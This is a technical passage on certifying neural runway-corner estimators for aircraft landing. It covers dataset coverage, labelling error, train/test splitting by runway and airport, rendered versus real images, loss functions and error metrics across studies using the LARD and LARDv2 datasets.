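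Under the 2025 draft, the three-network DAL A design could not qualify. ARP4754 would require either one independent component at level A or two at level B, and the draft provides no way for a network to reach either level. A landing system with a level C corner estimator might qualify if a conventional, independent safeguard at level A could catch the estimator's errors. The safeguard's objectives, starting with its conditional miss rate, would be as demanding as any placed on the network.

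## Building and splitting the data

Each condition in the ODD needs a parameter, a range and a way to find the parameter's value for every image. Without these, a data team working from an ODD such as "daylight approaches to marked runways" can't tell which images to collect or when they have enough.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes the aircraft's position and orientation with six parameters: the distance along the approach, a vertical and a lateral path angle, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The path angles lie between the runway centreline and a line from the aiming point to the aircraft. The aiming point is the landing target, 300 m beyond the threshold (the line that marks the start of the runway). The ranges of all six parameters form a landing cone, the same one defined in *LARD* (Ducoffe,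 Carrere et al., 2025), the paper on the first version of the LARD dataset. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) revised the cone for LARDv2. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), Daedalean's report on its joint project with the FAA, uses different ranges for light aircraft.

| Parameter | Dario and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues | Balduzzi and colleagues |
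|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15–5.6 km | 0.28–6 km | 0.56–3.7 km |
| Vertical angle | 2.2–3.8° | 1.8–5.2° | 2.5–8° |
| Lateral angle | ±4° | ±3° | ±5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° far out, ±10° close in | up to 30° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° | up to 20° |
| Yaw from runway heading | ±10° | ±24° far out, ±18.5° close in | up to 30° |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight, no fog or rain | Clear daylight | Sun at least 5° up, visibility at least 4 km |
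| Runway | Threshold stripes, fully visible, only one runway whose cone contains the aircraft | Threshold stripes, one or several runways | Hard surface, visible centreline and number |

Each group measures the angles in this table from a different point, so the values are not directly comparable. Balduzzi and colleagues measure the lateral angle from a point 2 km beyond the runway threshold, so at their closest distance a 5° limit allows the aircraft to be 224 m off the centreline. LARDv2 measures it from the threshold, and the same limit at that distance would allow 49 m. A data requirement therefore has to state the origin of each angle as well as its range.

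Light and weather are harder to express as numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues record the sun's height and direction, cloud, rain, season and whether the runway lights are on. They also set limits that software can check on the image itself, including brightness between 30 and 140 and contrast between 25 and 95. These limits exclude frames that are too dark or washed out overall, but would probably pass a frame with normal average brightness in which glare hides one corner.

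### Coverage of single parameters and of combinations

The simplest check is a histogram of each parameter, which shows whether any part of its range is empty. Balduzzi and colleagues found too few images in poor weather and none of runways wider than 50 m. They also found a need for images with desert surroundings. They then plotted parameters in pairs. Most images had small lateral angles and descent angles between 3.5° and 4.5°, as in ordinary flying. Very few combined a steep descent with a large lateral angle, or a large yaw with a short distance, because both combinations are dangerous to fly.

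Histograms of single parameters can miss gaps in the combinations of values that a dataset covers. Suppose a team divides each of three parameters into ten intervals and collects ten images, the first with all three values in the lowest interval, the second with all three in the next, and so on. Every interval in each histogram then contains an image, but the images cover only 10 of the 1,000 possible combinations.

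A coverage ratio counts the combinations directly. If there are $m$ continuous parameters, each divided into $n$ intervals, and $p$ discrete ones, where parameter $j$ has $|D_j|$ possible values, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cells containing at least one image}}{n^m\prod_{j=1}^{p}|D_j|}.$$

Balduzzi and colleagues had images in about 700 of the 1,000 cells for the position parameters at $n=10$. They attribute the empty cells to dangerous flight situations and conclude that their data are not complete enough.

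The number of cells grows quickly as parameters are added. All six position and attitude parameters give a million cells at the same resolution, and the project's roughly 200,000 real images could fill at most a fifth of them. Four seasons and three kinds of weather would raise the total to 12 million. Developers cannot cover every cell at that resolution, so they have to justify the combinations they check. Low sun and yaw should be checked together, for example, because they determine whether the camera faces the glare. A filled cell is also weak evidence if all its images come from a single approach.

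Balduzzi and colleagues want the data to match the distribution of conditions in service as well as cover their range. LARDv2 draws poses uniformly from its ranges, so positions near the edge of the cone are much more common than on real approaches. This helps to expose weaknesses but distorts the average failure rate. Suppose a model exceeds its tolerance on 0.1% of central images and 5% of those near the edge. A test set split equally between the two gives a failure rate of 2.55%. If only 2% of images in service are near the edge, the failure rate in service is about 0.2%. Testers can correct for this by weighting each cell's result by its share of real operations, provided they know that share and have enough images in the cell.

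### LARD and LARDv2

Both public datasets consist almost entirely of rendered images:

| | LARD | LARDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | About 16,600 | About 110,000 |
| Real images | 103 | None |
| Sources | Google Earth Studio, landing videos | Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Rendered image size | 2,448 × 2,648 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| Airports in rendered images | 16 for training, 40 for testing | 260, about half for each |

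Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps use satellite imagery, while X-Plane and Flight Simulator are flight simulators with modelled runways and scenery. LARDv2 uses a single file to specify the aircraft's pose, and each source renders its own image of the scene.

The 103 real images in LARD make up about 0.6% of the dataset. Ducoffe and colleagues took them from landing videos on the web and marked the corners by hand. They had no record of the camera's parameters or the aircraft's position, so a tester can measure pixel errors on these images but cannot check the resulting pose or confirm that the aircraft was inside the cone.

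Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 rendered training images, found only 7,868 inside the cone, and removed the others before training. Ducoffe and colleagues give a total of 14,433, and the difference is probably the images of five runways they reserved for comparing rendered with real images. They generated poses by adding Gaussian noise to the middle of each parameter's range, which may explain why so many images fall outside the cone, since such noise has no hard limit. If each of the six parameters independently had a 93% chance of staying in range, all six would do so about 65% of the time, close to the observed 64%.

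LARDv2 has gaps caused by the quality of its sources. Bougacha and colleagues began with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 whose satellite images were too poor. They planned 30 images of each runway from each source, nearly 150,000 in all, and lost about a quarter. Some camera positions were inside a hillside, and some runways had missing markings or a surface that rose and fell every few tens of metres. Aircraft land at the 40 excluded airports, so a landing system meant to serve them would need images of them from other sources.

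Both datasets show only clear daylight. The simulators could add cloud, rain and darkness, but Bougacha and colleagues left these out because the satellite-based sources cannot reproduce them.

LARDv2 includes images from just outside the cone, in an "extended" band that reaches up to twice the normal limits. It does so because a few metres of disagreement between sources can put the same pose inside the cone in one picture and outside it in another. Including the band in training increased the number of runways a detector found there from 4,632 to 7,808 out of 8,178. The detector's score on the strict ODD fell, partly because the scoring counted runways detected in the band as false alarms.

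### How labels limit the accuracy that a test can show

Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a trained person takes about 20 seconds to label a real frame, or some 1,100 hours for 200,000 frames. A separate team does the labelling, and the developers inspect a small random sample of each batch, which they may accept or reject but not correct. This rule makes sense because correcting the sampled mistakes would leave the same kinds of mistake in the rest of the batch. Small samples can still miss rare errors. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 50 contains no wrong label about 60% of the time.

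Software does most of the labelling for rendered images. Someone records the latitude, longitude and altitude of each runway corner once, and the software uses the known camera pose to project the corners into every image. In LARD, one set of coordinates is used to label about 450 training images, so a mistake in those coordinates recurs in all of them.

Such mistakes are common in the open database of runway corners that LARDv2 started from. Positions there are usually a few metres off, and the error can be larger after repainting. The image sources also disagree with one another by similar amounts. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the corners again in each source:

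1. They placed a virtual camera above each runway threshold, pointing straight down.
2. They reviewed the pictures and discarded runways with missing or unclear markings.
3. They labelled the threshold stripes in 500 pictures by hand and trained a detector to find the stripes, and so the two corners, in the others.
4. They converted the corners' pixel positions back to geographic coordinates.

The labels now depend on another neural network, so a safety case would have to show how accurate that network is, for instance by comparing its output with surveyed corners.

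The effect of a label error on the pose depends on its direction. If both near corners are labelled 3 m too far to the left, the estimated position is 3 m off sideways. If one corner is 3 m too far inward, a 45 m runway appears to be 42 m wide, and a network that reproduced the label exactly would overestimate an aircraft's 4 km distance from the runway by about 286 m. Inconsistent definitions of a corner can cause the same kind of error. If one annotator includes a 0.9 m painted stripe along each edge of the runway and another leaves it out, their widths differ by 1.8 m, or 4%, which changes the estimated distance by 160 m at 4 km.

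A test never compares the network with the truth, only with the label. Write $e$ for the network's true error in one coordinate and $\varepsilon$ for the label's error. The measured error is then $r=e-\varepsilon$, and if the two are independent,

$$\sigma_r^2=\sigma_e^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

Even a perfect network, with $\sigma_e=0$, would have a measured error of $\sigma_\varepsilon$. At a distance of 2 km, where the tolerance worked out earlier is 0.7 pixels, Gaussian label errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels would make a perfect network appear to exceed the tolerance on about 16% of coordinates. Testers can estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon$ by having two people label the same frames independently, since the variance of the difference between their labels is $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. They can then subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from the measured error variance, but the result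 is only as good as the estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

Errors shared by the training and test labels make a network look better than it is. If annotators always place the threshold slightly too far down the runway, the network learns to do the same and the test records no error. Having two people label each frame won't reveal this if both follow the same instructions. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend comparing the labels with an independent source, such as satellite-navigation tracks.

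Gross label errors limit how low a failure rate a test can confirm. If one approach in 1,000 has a badly wrong label, a tester cannot confirm a failure rate of one in 2,000 without examining each apparent failure. Examining them removes false failures but doesn't find false passes, in which the network and the label are wrong in the same way.

### When the image does not determine the target

An accurate label can still give the network an impossible task when a picture shows two runways, because either set of corners could be the right answer. This can happen at the parallel-runway airports that make up about 64% of LARDv2. The original LARD avoided the problem by requiring the aircraft to be in the cone of only one runway. This excluded much real traffic, since airports with two or more runways handle about 80% of commercial flights, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

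Suppose a corner's horizontal position is $a$ for the left runway and $b$ for the right, and each is the label half the time. A network trained on squared error then minimises

$$\tfrac12(y-a)^2+\tfrac12(y-b)^2,$$

and the best answer is $y=(a+b)/2$, on the grass between the runways. For runways 300 m apart, seen from 4 km with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, this is about 112 pixels from either correct position. More images of the same kind would not help, because the missing information is which runway the aircraft has been cleared to use.

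The coloured square that Valentin and colleagues add to the image supplies this information, but only as left, right or centre. At Los Angeles, aircraft landing towards the west may use runway 24L, 24R, 25L or 25R, so "left" fits two of the four. The square also introduces a new failure, because the network may locate the wrong runway very precisely if it receives the wrong colour. A qualification set for such a design should include images with missing and incorrect selections, to show which errors the rest of the system would have to catch.

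### Splitting by runway

If developers shuffle all their images and hold back a random tenth for testing, the test is far too easy. Daedalean's camera recorded six frames a second, so an approach of about 90 seconds produced some 540 frames. A light aircraft flying at 35 m/s moves about 6 m between frames. At 2 km, this changes the image width of a 45 m runway by only about 0.2 pixels in the earlier example. Almost every held-back frame therefore has a near-copy in the training data, and a network that has memorised the scene can score well on it. This is data leakage, in which information from the evaluation set reaches the model during training.

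Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's median error in estimating the runway threshold was 1.6 pixels on random held-back frames and 17.3 pixels on runways absent from training. The error on random frames is therefore almost no guide to the network's accuracy at a new runway.

Dario and colleagues therefore assigned all images of each runway to the same set. They trained on 6,410 images from 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images from 5 others. Because each runway counts as one case, the validation set has only 5 cases for judging how well the estimator works on new runways.

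Splitting the data by runway can still leak information from training into validation. In LARD, each landing direction has its own runway number, so the 32 training runways are 16 physical strips, each at a different airport. A random draw can put one direction of a strip in training and the opposite direction in validation, so that both sets show the same pavement and much of the same scenery. Bougacha and colleagues prevent this by splitting LARDv2 by airport, which also keeps images rendered from the same pose by different sources in the same set.

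The right split depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | What to hold back |
|---|---|
| The model works on new approaches to known runways | Whole approaches, preferably whole flights |
| It works on new runways at known airports | Every image of those runways, in both directions |
| It works at new airports | Every image from those airports |
| It works in a new season or type of weather | Every image taken in that condition |

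A company that trains on every runway it will serve can rely on the first claim, but it then has to collect data and test again before adding a destination.

### Independent qualification data

Test data can make a model look better than it is, even if the model never trained on it. If the same people choose the flights, write the labelling instructions and look up the runway coordinates for both the training and test sets, their misunderstandings will affect both. Balduzzi and colleagues would ideally have a different team build the test set directly from the requirements. If that team reads "fairly maintained runway" differently and collects different images, the mismatch reveals before certification that the ODD is ambiguous.

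The training and test sets should be independent samples of the same conditions, so the test set does not need to be unusually hard. They can share a camera model, because the aircraft will use that camera, but they should not share an unverified source of labels. In LARDv2, the labels in both sets depend on the same corner-finding network, so a systematic error in that network would affect both training and testing.

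Daedalean's procedure was to set test recordings aside immediately after collection and leave them unlabelled and unexamined until the final verification. Its storage system prevents changes and deletions and records which files went into each dataset, so an auditor can check for overlap. For the FAA project, though, the company omitted the test set because of cost and time and used its validation images instead. The published error figures therefore come from data that guided the design.

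Using a test set repeatedly has the same effect. Suppose the pass mark is at most 4 failures in 1,000 independent approaches, and a model really fails on 1% of approaches. It has about a 2.9% chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit 20 such models and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.029)^{20}\approx 0.44 .$$

Successive versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, so the real figure would be lower. But developers who see which images failed can also collect similar images and train on them, which in effect turns the test set into validation data.

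Using the test set repeatedly does no harm if nobody makes a choice based on the result. EASA's process requires using it at least twice, before and after the model is converted for the aircraft. The number of uses should be fixed in advance and each one logged. If developers change a model because it failed, they need new test data. A good score on LARDv2's public test half is useful for research but weak as qualification evidence, since anyone can download the images and tune a model to them.

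### What rendered images can stand in for

Flight data are slow to collect and leave out positions that pilots are unwilling to fly. Three two-hour flights in Florida gave Daedalean about 40 approaches and 20,000 images. Rendering one source's share of LARDv2 takes 15 to 40 hours on ordinary hardware. A renderer can also place the aircraft steeply above the path and far to one side, fill empty cells in a coverage table, and change the sunlight while keeping everything else the same.

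Balduzzi and colleagues used about 30,000 rendered images alongside the real ones. They also altered the training images with crops, rotations, brightness changes and small viewpoint changes, which produced about 100 million training samples. They kept altered images out of the validation sets and put rendered images in a separate validation set. Altering images varies the lighting and position but adds no new runways.

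A network may perform well on rendered images by relying on features that a real camera never records. The best public evidence is in LARDv2, for which Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven runway detectors: five on one image source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other sources. Google Earth Studio was the best single source to train on, and the detector trained on all sources had the best average.

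Those results show that success in one renderer may not carry over even to another renderer. They are less informative about real cameras, because none of the test images was real, and about keypoints, because the comparison scored bounding boxes. One of its main measures accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. A box 34 pixels wide can be 11 pixels off to the side and still pass, an error many times larger than a typical keypoint tolerance. Variety may also not be the only reason the detector trained on everything led, because it had more training images and had seen every source in the test.

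A convincing check would use pairs of real and rendered images. Engineers would fly an approach while accurately recording position and attitude, render each frame from the recorded pose, and run the network on both versions. Since the runway and geometry are the same, any consistent difference in error comes from the rendering, the camera or the labels. Without pairs, these causes are hard to separate from differences in runway and geometry. Balduzzi and colleagues report a median threshold error of 0.8 pixels on held-back rendered images and 1.6 pixels on held-back real ones. The rendered scenes might be easier, or the gap might come from human label errors, which only the real images have. LARD reserves five runways for comparing rendered and real images, but it lacks the recorded camera poses needed for exact pairs.

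The comparison between real and rendered images has to include large errors as well as the average, because the rare large ones cause the hazard. It should also cover each light and weather condition the rendered images will represent. If the real and rendered errors agree throughout, testers have grounds to count rendered approaches when estimating the failure rate under the conditions compared. Where the errors disagree, rendered images can still reveal weaknesses for engineers to investigate in flight.

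Developers cannot collect pairs of real and rendered images at positions that are too dangerous to fly, which is where they most need rendered images. They can fly towards the edge of the safe region and check whether the difference between the estimator's errors on real and rendered images grows as they approach it. If the difference stays small, they have some reason to trust the renderer a little beyond the edge, but this is still an extrapolation.

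## Training the model and measuring its error on known and unseen inputs

After splitting the images, the developers train the network and measure how far its predicted corners lie from the labelled ones. The training record shows how they arrived at one particular set of weights, and the error figures measure how the network with those weights performs on a particular set of images.

### What a training record can support

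A complete record of a training run lists the data files, the network's design, the loss, the settings of the training algorithm, the stopping rule and the software versions. It also gives the random seed, a number that determines every random choice in the run, such as the order of the images. With this record, another engineer can repeat the run and check that the resulting network has the same errors.

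The 2026 paper by Valentin and colleagues gives many of these details for a runway-corner estimator. They started from DINOv2-S, a small general-purpose vision network that Meta had pretrained on about 142 million unlabelled images, and trained it on LARDv2 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images). They used a step size for the pretrained part that was a tenth of the one for the new final layer, so that training changed the existing features only slightly. For comparison, they trained the same design from random weights for twice as many epochs. They repeated both procedures with five seeds.

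The rule for stopping training affects how much a later score can be trusted. Xwing kept the weights with the lowest validation loss, so its choice depended on the validation images. A team can avoid this dependence by fixing the number of epochs before it sees any results. Either rule can be acceptable, but a reviewer needs to know which one the team followed and how many other runs it discarded.

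Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much the error varies by chance. With pretraining, the mean test error over the five seeds was 4.39 pixels, with a spread of 0.14 pixels. Without it, the error was 7.45 pixels, with a spread of 0.17. The 3-pixel difference is about twenty times the spread, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Repeated runs can also show that a change made no clear difference. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, adding runway lines to a corner detector raised its corner score from 48.4 to 48.7 out of 100, which is well within the noise because the standard deviations over three runs were 0.5 and 0.8.

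The spread over seeds doesn't show how the error would change at other airports, which is a larger source of uncertainty, because all five networks had the same training images and the same test images. An aircraft also carries only one network, so the team has to pick one without looking at the test scores and report that network's own error rather than the average of the five.

The record should state where pretrained weights came from, because their origin can matter more than anything the landing team does. Valentin and colleagues' two procedures gave almost the same mean error on the training images, 1.6 pixels with pretraining and 1.7 without. A reviewer who saw only those figures would have judged the networks equally good, but the test error was 3 pixels larger without pretraining. The advantage came from images that the landing team neither chose nor checked against the ODD. The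 team also can't easily rule out that some of these images show the test airports. Such a leak would probably do less harm than one in the landing data, because the pretraining images have no corner labels.

Valentin and colleagues (2025) describe training on a random 80% of the LARD training data and validating on the other 20%, but the image counts they give, 10,093 and 1,261, are 89% and 11% of their total. The counts would fit an 80/10/10 split of about 12,600 images, with a third part that the paper doesn't mention, though this is a guess. LARD's own training set has 14,433 images, so some may have been filtered out before the split. Nobody could rebuild the split from the published description, so an auditor would need the list of files.

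A record applies to only one set of weights. Klushyn and colleagues note that changing a validated model's predictions may require evaluating or certifying it again. They therefore freeze the trained network and add layers that estimate uncertainty without changing the predicted corners.

### How the loss decides which errors remain

Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the shape of the loss determines how hard each error pulls on the network. Let $r$ be the distance in pixels between a predicted corner and its label. Three common choices are

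$$L_{\text{sq}}=\tfrac12 r^2,\qquad L_{\text{Huber}}=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & r\le\delta\\ \delta\,(r-\tfrac12\delta) & r>\delta\end{cases},\qquad L_{\text{OKS}}=1-e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Object keypoint similarity (OKS) is a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as a predicted keypoint gets farther from its label. The width of this falloff, $\sigma$, is a fixed tolerance multiplied by the square root of the object's area in the image. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* uses a tolerance of 0.035. At that tolerance, $\sigma$ is about 1.7 pixels for a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long, seen from 4 km on a 3° path with a 3,000-pixel focal length.

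The table shows the pull from a single corner, scaled so that all three losses agree for very small errors, with $\delta=8$ pixels:

| Error | Squared | Huber | OKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 px | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 4 px | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 px | 8 | 8 | 0.0001 |
| 40 px | 40 | 8 | 0 |

With squared error, one corner that is 40 pixels off contributes as much to the gradient as forty corners that are each 1 pixel off. If the large error comes from a wrong label or a hidden corner, training makes good predictions worse to reduce it. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues therefore chose the Huber loss with an 8-pixel breakpoint, which they found necessary because LARDv2 contains occluded and otherwise difficult images.

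The OKS loss goes much further and gives almost no weight to a corner that is 8 pixels off. Klushyn and colleagues point out that the loss determines which errors training corrects. They name this saturating shape as one cause of heavy tails, meaning that large errors occur more often than a Gaussian distribution would predict. They also list occlusion, corners outside the frame, ambiguity and noisy labels as causes. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* cites earlier work in which the OKS loss trained more stably and scored higher than a loss proportional to the error. That score is based on OKS, so it hardly distinguishes a corner that is 8 pixels off from one that is 80 pixels off. A developer who chooses a loss by this score may accept worse rare errors without noticing.

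### Measures of error and what each one hides

The usual error for a corner is the straight-line distance between the prediction $(\hat x,\hat y)$ and the label $(x,y)$:

$$e=\sqrt{(\hat x-x)^2+(\hat y-y)^2}.$$

Some papers instead average the absolute error in each coordinate separately. If both coordinates have independent Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation $s$, the average absolute error is $0.80s$ and the average distance is $1.25s$. The same network's reported error is therefore about 57% higher when measured as average distance.

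| Measure | What it gives | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pixel error | Average over all corners | Whether a few gross mistakes account for most of it |
| Median pixel error | Error that half the images stay below | How bad the worse half is |
| 99th-percentile error | Error that 1% of images exceed | How large those errors are, and whether they come from one approach |
| Share within a tolerance | Fraction of corners that pass | How far off the failed corners are |
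| Error by distance | Separate figures for far and near images | Differences in light or runway within a band |
| Pose error | Error in metres, by direction | Images with no pose solution, and corner errors that happen to cancel |

Suppose a tester compares two invented models on the same 1,000 images:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 900 images | 0.5 px | 1.2 px |
| Error on 80 images | 2 px | 2 px |
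| Error on 20 images | 40 px | 2 px |
| Median | 0.5 px | 1.2 px |
| Mean | 1.41 px | 1.28 px |
| 95th percentile | 2 px | 2 px |
| 99th percentile | 40 px | 2 px |

Model A has a clearly lower median error, the same 95th-percentile error and only a slightly higher mean error, but it is far more dangerous. On one image in 50, its estimate of the runway's width is wrong by 40 pixels. At 2 km, where the runway in the earlier example is 67.5 pixels wide, that error makes the estimated distance 744 m too short or 2.9 km too long.

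The table doesn't show how the 20 bad images are grouped. The filter will probably suppress most of the errors if each image comes from a different approach, but if the images are consecutive frames from one approach at ten images a second, the position is badly wrong for two seconds. Testers should therefore also report the longest run of bad images in each approach, which requires image sequences. LARDv2 can't provide these because its images show separate random positions.

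The consequences of a pixel error also depend heavily on the corner and the direction. In their 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues show a prediction that places the far end of the runway 184 m too close to the aircraft. For the 3 km runway seen from 4 km in the example above, this mistake moves the far corners by only 2.4 pixels, while a 184 m mistake at the near end would move the near corners by 7.6 pixels. An average over all four corners weights every pixel equally, so the far-end mistake counts less than a third as much as the near-end one.

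Pose error avoids this problem because it measures the error in what the aircraft uses. Measuring it requires an accurate record of the true pose, and the result depends on the camera, the runway and the solver as well as on the network. Testers also have to count the images for which the solver fails. If they leave those out, a worse network can have a lower average error because its complete failures on the hardest images are excluded.

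*Keyline Detection with YOLO* reports corner accuracy on 683 real test images from 38 approaches at ten airports absent from the training data. A detected runway passes if its OKS score, averaged over the visible corners, reaches a threshold, and the final score averages the results for thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If all the corners were equally far off, the lowest and highest thresholds would allow errors of 2.0 and 0.5 pixels in the 4 km example. At 1 km they would allow 5.2 and 1.4 pixels, because the tolerance grows with the size of the runway in the image. The corner-only model scored 48.4.

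A second measure in the same study, easier to relate to landing, is the share of images with at least three accurately placed features, the minimum that a pose solver needs. The rate was 71.3% for the corner-only model and 99.3% for the model that also finds runway lines. Only 77.7% of the images have three corners in view, so most of the corner-only model's shortfall comes from corners outside the frame rather than misplaced ones. Even three accurate features don't guarantee an accurate pose. For example, the left edge, right edge and centreline would not fix the distance along the approach. The study reports no errors in pixels or metres, so its scores can't be compared with those for LARD and LARDv2.

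### New images of known runways

"Unseen" can mean a new image, a new runway or a new condition, such as night when all the training images show day. An error figure means little unless the reader knows which of these the test involved.

In their 2025 comparison, Valentin and colleagues almost certainly validated on new images of runways that also appeared in the training images. They describe choosing images at random, and the LARD training set has about 450 images of each of its 32 runways, according to Ducoffe and colleagues. The chance that every image of one runway would fall into a random 20% validation split is $0.2^{450}$, which is effectively zero. The exception would be if the team split the data by runway without saying so.

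They compared soft-argmax with direct regression through a fully connected head. They combined each with three standard image networks, and report these mean errors on the validation images:

| Image network | Fully connected head | Soft-argmax head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 px | 0.80 px |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 px | 0.65 px |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 px | 0.50 px |

Soft-argmax did better in every pair, and its advantage grew with the more elaborate networks. Each row uses the same image network and data for both heads, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The size of the gap is less certain because the paper doesn't report how much the results varied across random seeds. The training settings came from the papers that introduced the image networks, so nobody had tuned them for runway corners. The error of 10.59 pixels may mean that this combination trained badly with those settings,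 and a different learning rate might have fixed it.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that soft-argmax performs better partly because it preserves the spatial layout and partly because its few weights make overfitting less likely. An overfitted network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. With ResNet18, whose feature maps have 512 channels, the soft-argmax head has only 2,052 weights for the four corners. Training errors would help to test the overfitting explanation, but the paper reports only validation errors. If the fully connected heads had small training errors and large validation errors, they were overfitting; if both were large, they had never learned the task.

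It is also somewhat unclear how the errors were averaged, because the figures are labeled as median results in the table's caption, mean pixel error in its column heading, and mean absolute error in the text. If they are medians over images, they don't show how large the errors are on the worst images.

In LARD, Ducoffe and colleagues provide a harder test of performance on new runways, with 2,221 rendered images of 79 runways at 40 airports absent from the training set. Valentin and colleagues measured accuracy on the validation images instead, so their figures support claims only about known runways in rendered clear daylight.

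### New airports

The 2026 study provides a training error and a test error for the same networks, averaged over five seeds:

| | Training mean | Training median | Test mean | Test median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.6 px | 1.3 px | 4.4 px | 1.9 px |
| From random weights | 1.7 px | 1.5 px | 7.4 px | 3.2 px |

The paper doesn't explicitly describe its data split. Bougacha and colleagues publish LARDv2 with about half the airports reserved for testing. The study's 47,472 test images are a little over half of the roughly 84,000 images in the four sources it used, which is consistent with that split. The test airports were therefore probably absent from the landing data used for training, though they may have appeared in the pretraining data.

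The mean error rose from the training images to the test images by a factor of 2.8 with pretraining and 4.4 without. This increase combines two effects, because the test images were new and also showed new airports. Measuring the error on held-back images of the training airports would separate them. Balduzzi and colleagues had this measurement for their network, and nearly all of the increase came from the new runways.

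The mean covers the errors of all visible corners, while the median is the middle value of each image's average corner error. For purely Gaussian errors, the two would still agree to within a few percent. In the pretrained network's test results, the mean is 2.3 times the median, so a minority of images must have very large errors.

The mean and median don't determine how common large errors are. Suppose 90% of images have an average error of 2 pixels and 10% have an average of 26. The overall mean is 4.4 pixels, the same as if 98% of images averaged 2 pixels and 2% averaged 122. Both cases are consistent with a median of about 1.9, but large errors are five times as frequent in the first. A 99th percentile would distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't give one.

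Valentin and colleagues attribute the tail to runways that are heavily occluded or partly out of frame. *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, however, says it didn't use the dataset because it lacks partly visible runways, so the explanation needs to be checked against the images. Choosing the wrong runway could also contribute to the tail, because the coloured mark doesn't always single one out. A better network might cope with occlusion but couldn't resolve that ambiguity.

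Pretraining reduced the mean and median errors by about 40% each. Valentin and colleagues write that the gap between the networks with and without pretraining widens in the tail. In pixels it does, from 1.3 at the median to 3.1 at the mean. Relative to the median error, though, the tail is about as heavy as before, so pretraining seems to have reduced small and large errors by similar proportions.

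They describe the median of 1.9 pixels as typically acceptable for computing the pose, but that depends on the camera. Bougacha and colleagues' sample scenario has a 60° field of view across 1,024 pixels, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. At 4 km, a 45 m runway is then only 10 pixels wide, and each pixel of width error changes the estimated distance by about 400 m. At 2 km, each pixel of error changes it by about 100 m. With this lens, the 0.7-pixel tolerance worked out earlier for 2 km shrinks to 0.2 pixels. Under those illustrative limits, the typical error would be several times too large, and errors in the tail would be larger still.

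An average over all distances also depends on how many images come from each distance. Bougacha and colleagues planned equal numbers of images at 6 to 4.5 km, 4.5 to 2.5 km and 2.5 to 0.28 km, but an aircraft flying at constant speed would spend about 26%, 35% and 39% of its time in those bands. They intend to report future detection results for each band. Corner errors should also be reported by band, because the tolerance in pixels changes so much with distance.

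The tail of the error distribution matters to anyone who uses a simple noise model in place of measured errors. Bruvik and colleagues add 1-pixel Gaussian noise to each coordinate, which gives an average corner error of 1.25 pixels. They allow for gross errors separately, assuming a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each corner. If 10% of the LARDv2 test images really had gross errors, the rate would be about a thousand times higher. Their simulated camera is much sharper than LARDv2's, so the pixel figures don't transfer directly. A developer would have to measure both the noise level and the gross-error rate for the actual network and camera.

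### Why the two sets of results cannot be ranked

A reader who saw only the headline figures might conclude that the 2025 network, at 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, was far more accurate than its 2026 successor at 4.4. The two studies measured different things:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Images scored | 1,261 validation images | 47,472 test images |
| Runways scored | Almost certainly known | Probably new |
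| Image sources | Google Earth Studio | Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps, X-Plane |
| Parallel runways | Only one runway the aircraft could be approaching | About 64% of images from airports with parallel runways |
| Error reported | Mean absolute pixel error | Straight-line distance per visible corner |
| Spread over seeds | None given | Five seeds |

The pixels themselves also differ in size, because the datasets have different resolutions and the cropping step shrinks some images.

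The 2026 training error of 1.6 pixels is the figure most comparable to the 2025 errors, because it also concerns known runways. If the 2025 errors are averages per coordinate, 0.80 pixels corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 1.3 pixels. That would remove most of the apparent difference, but the comparison would still be loose because the 2025 figure comes from validation images and the 2026 figure from training images. Ranking the two designs would require training both on the same images, testing them on the same new airports and repeating each run with several seeds.

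### New conditions

LARD and LARDv2 can't be used to measure error at night, because their rendered images all show clear daylight. The test images in *Keyline Detection with YOLO* include night approaches, but the study gives no separate score for them. The best available night-time figures come from the runway alignment network that Paul and colleagues examined, but that network outputs lateral position and heading, not corners.

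The public dataset behind it has images from the morning, the afternoon, overcast weather and night. Its creators trained one network on each condition and a fifth on all four, then tested every network on every condition. The table gives the squared-error loss for the two outputs together:

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
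| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

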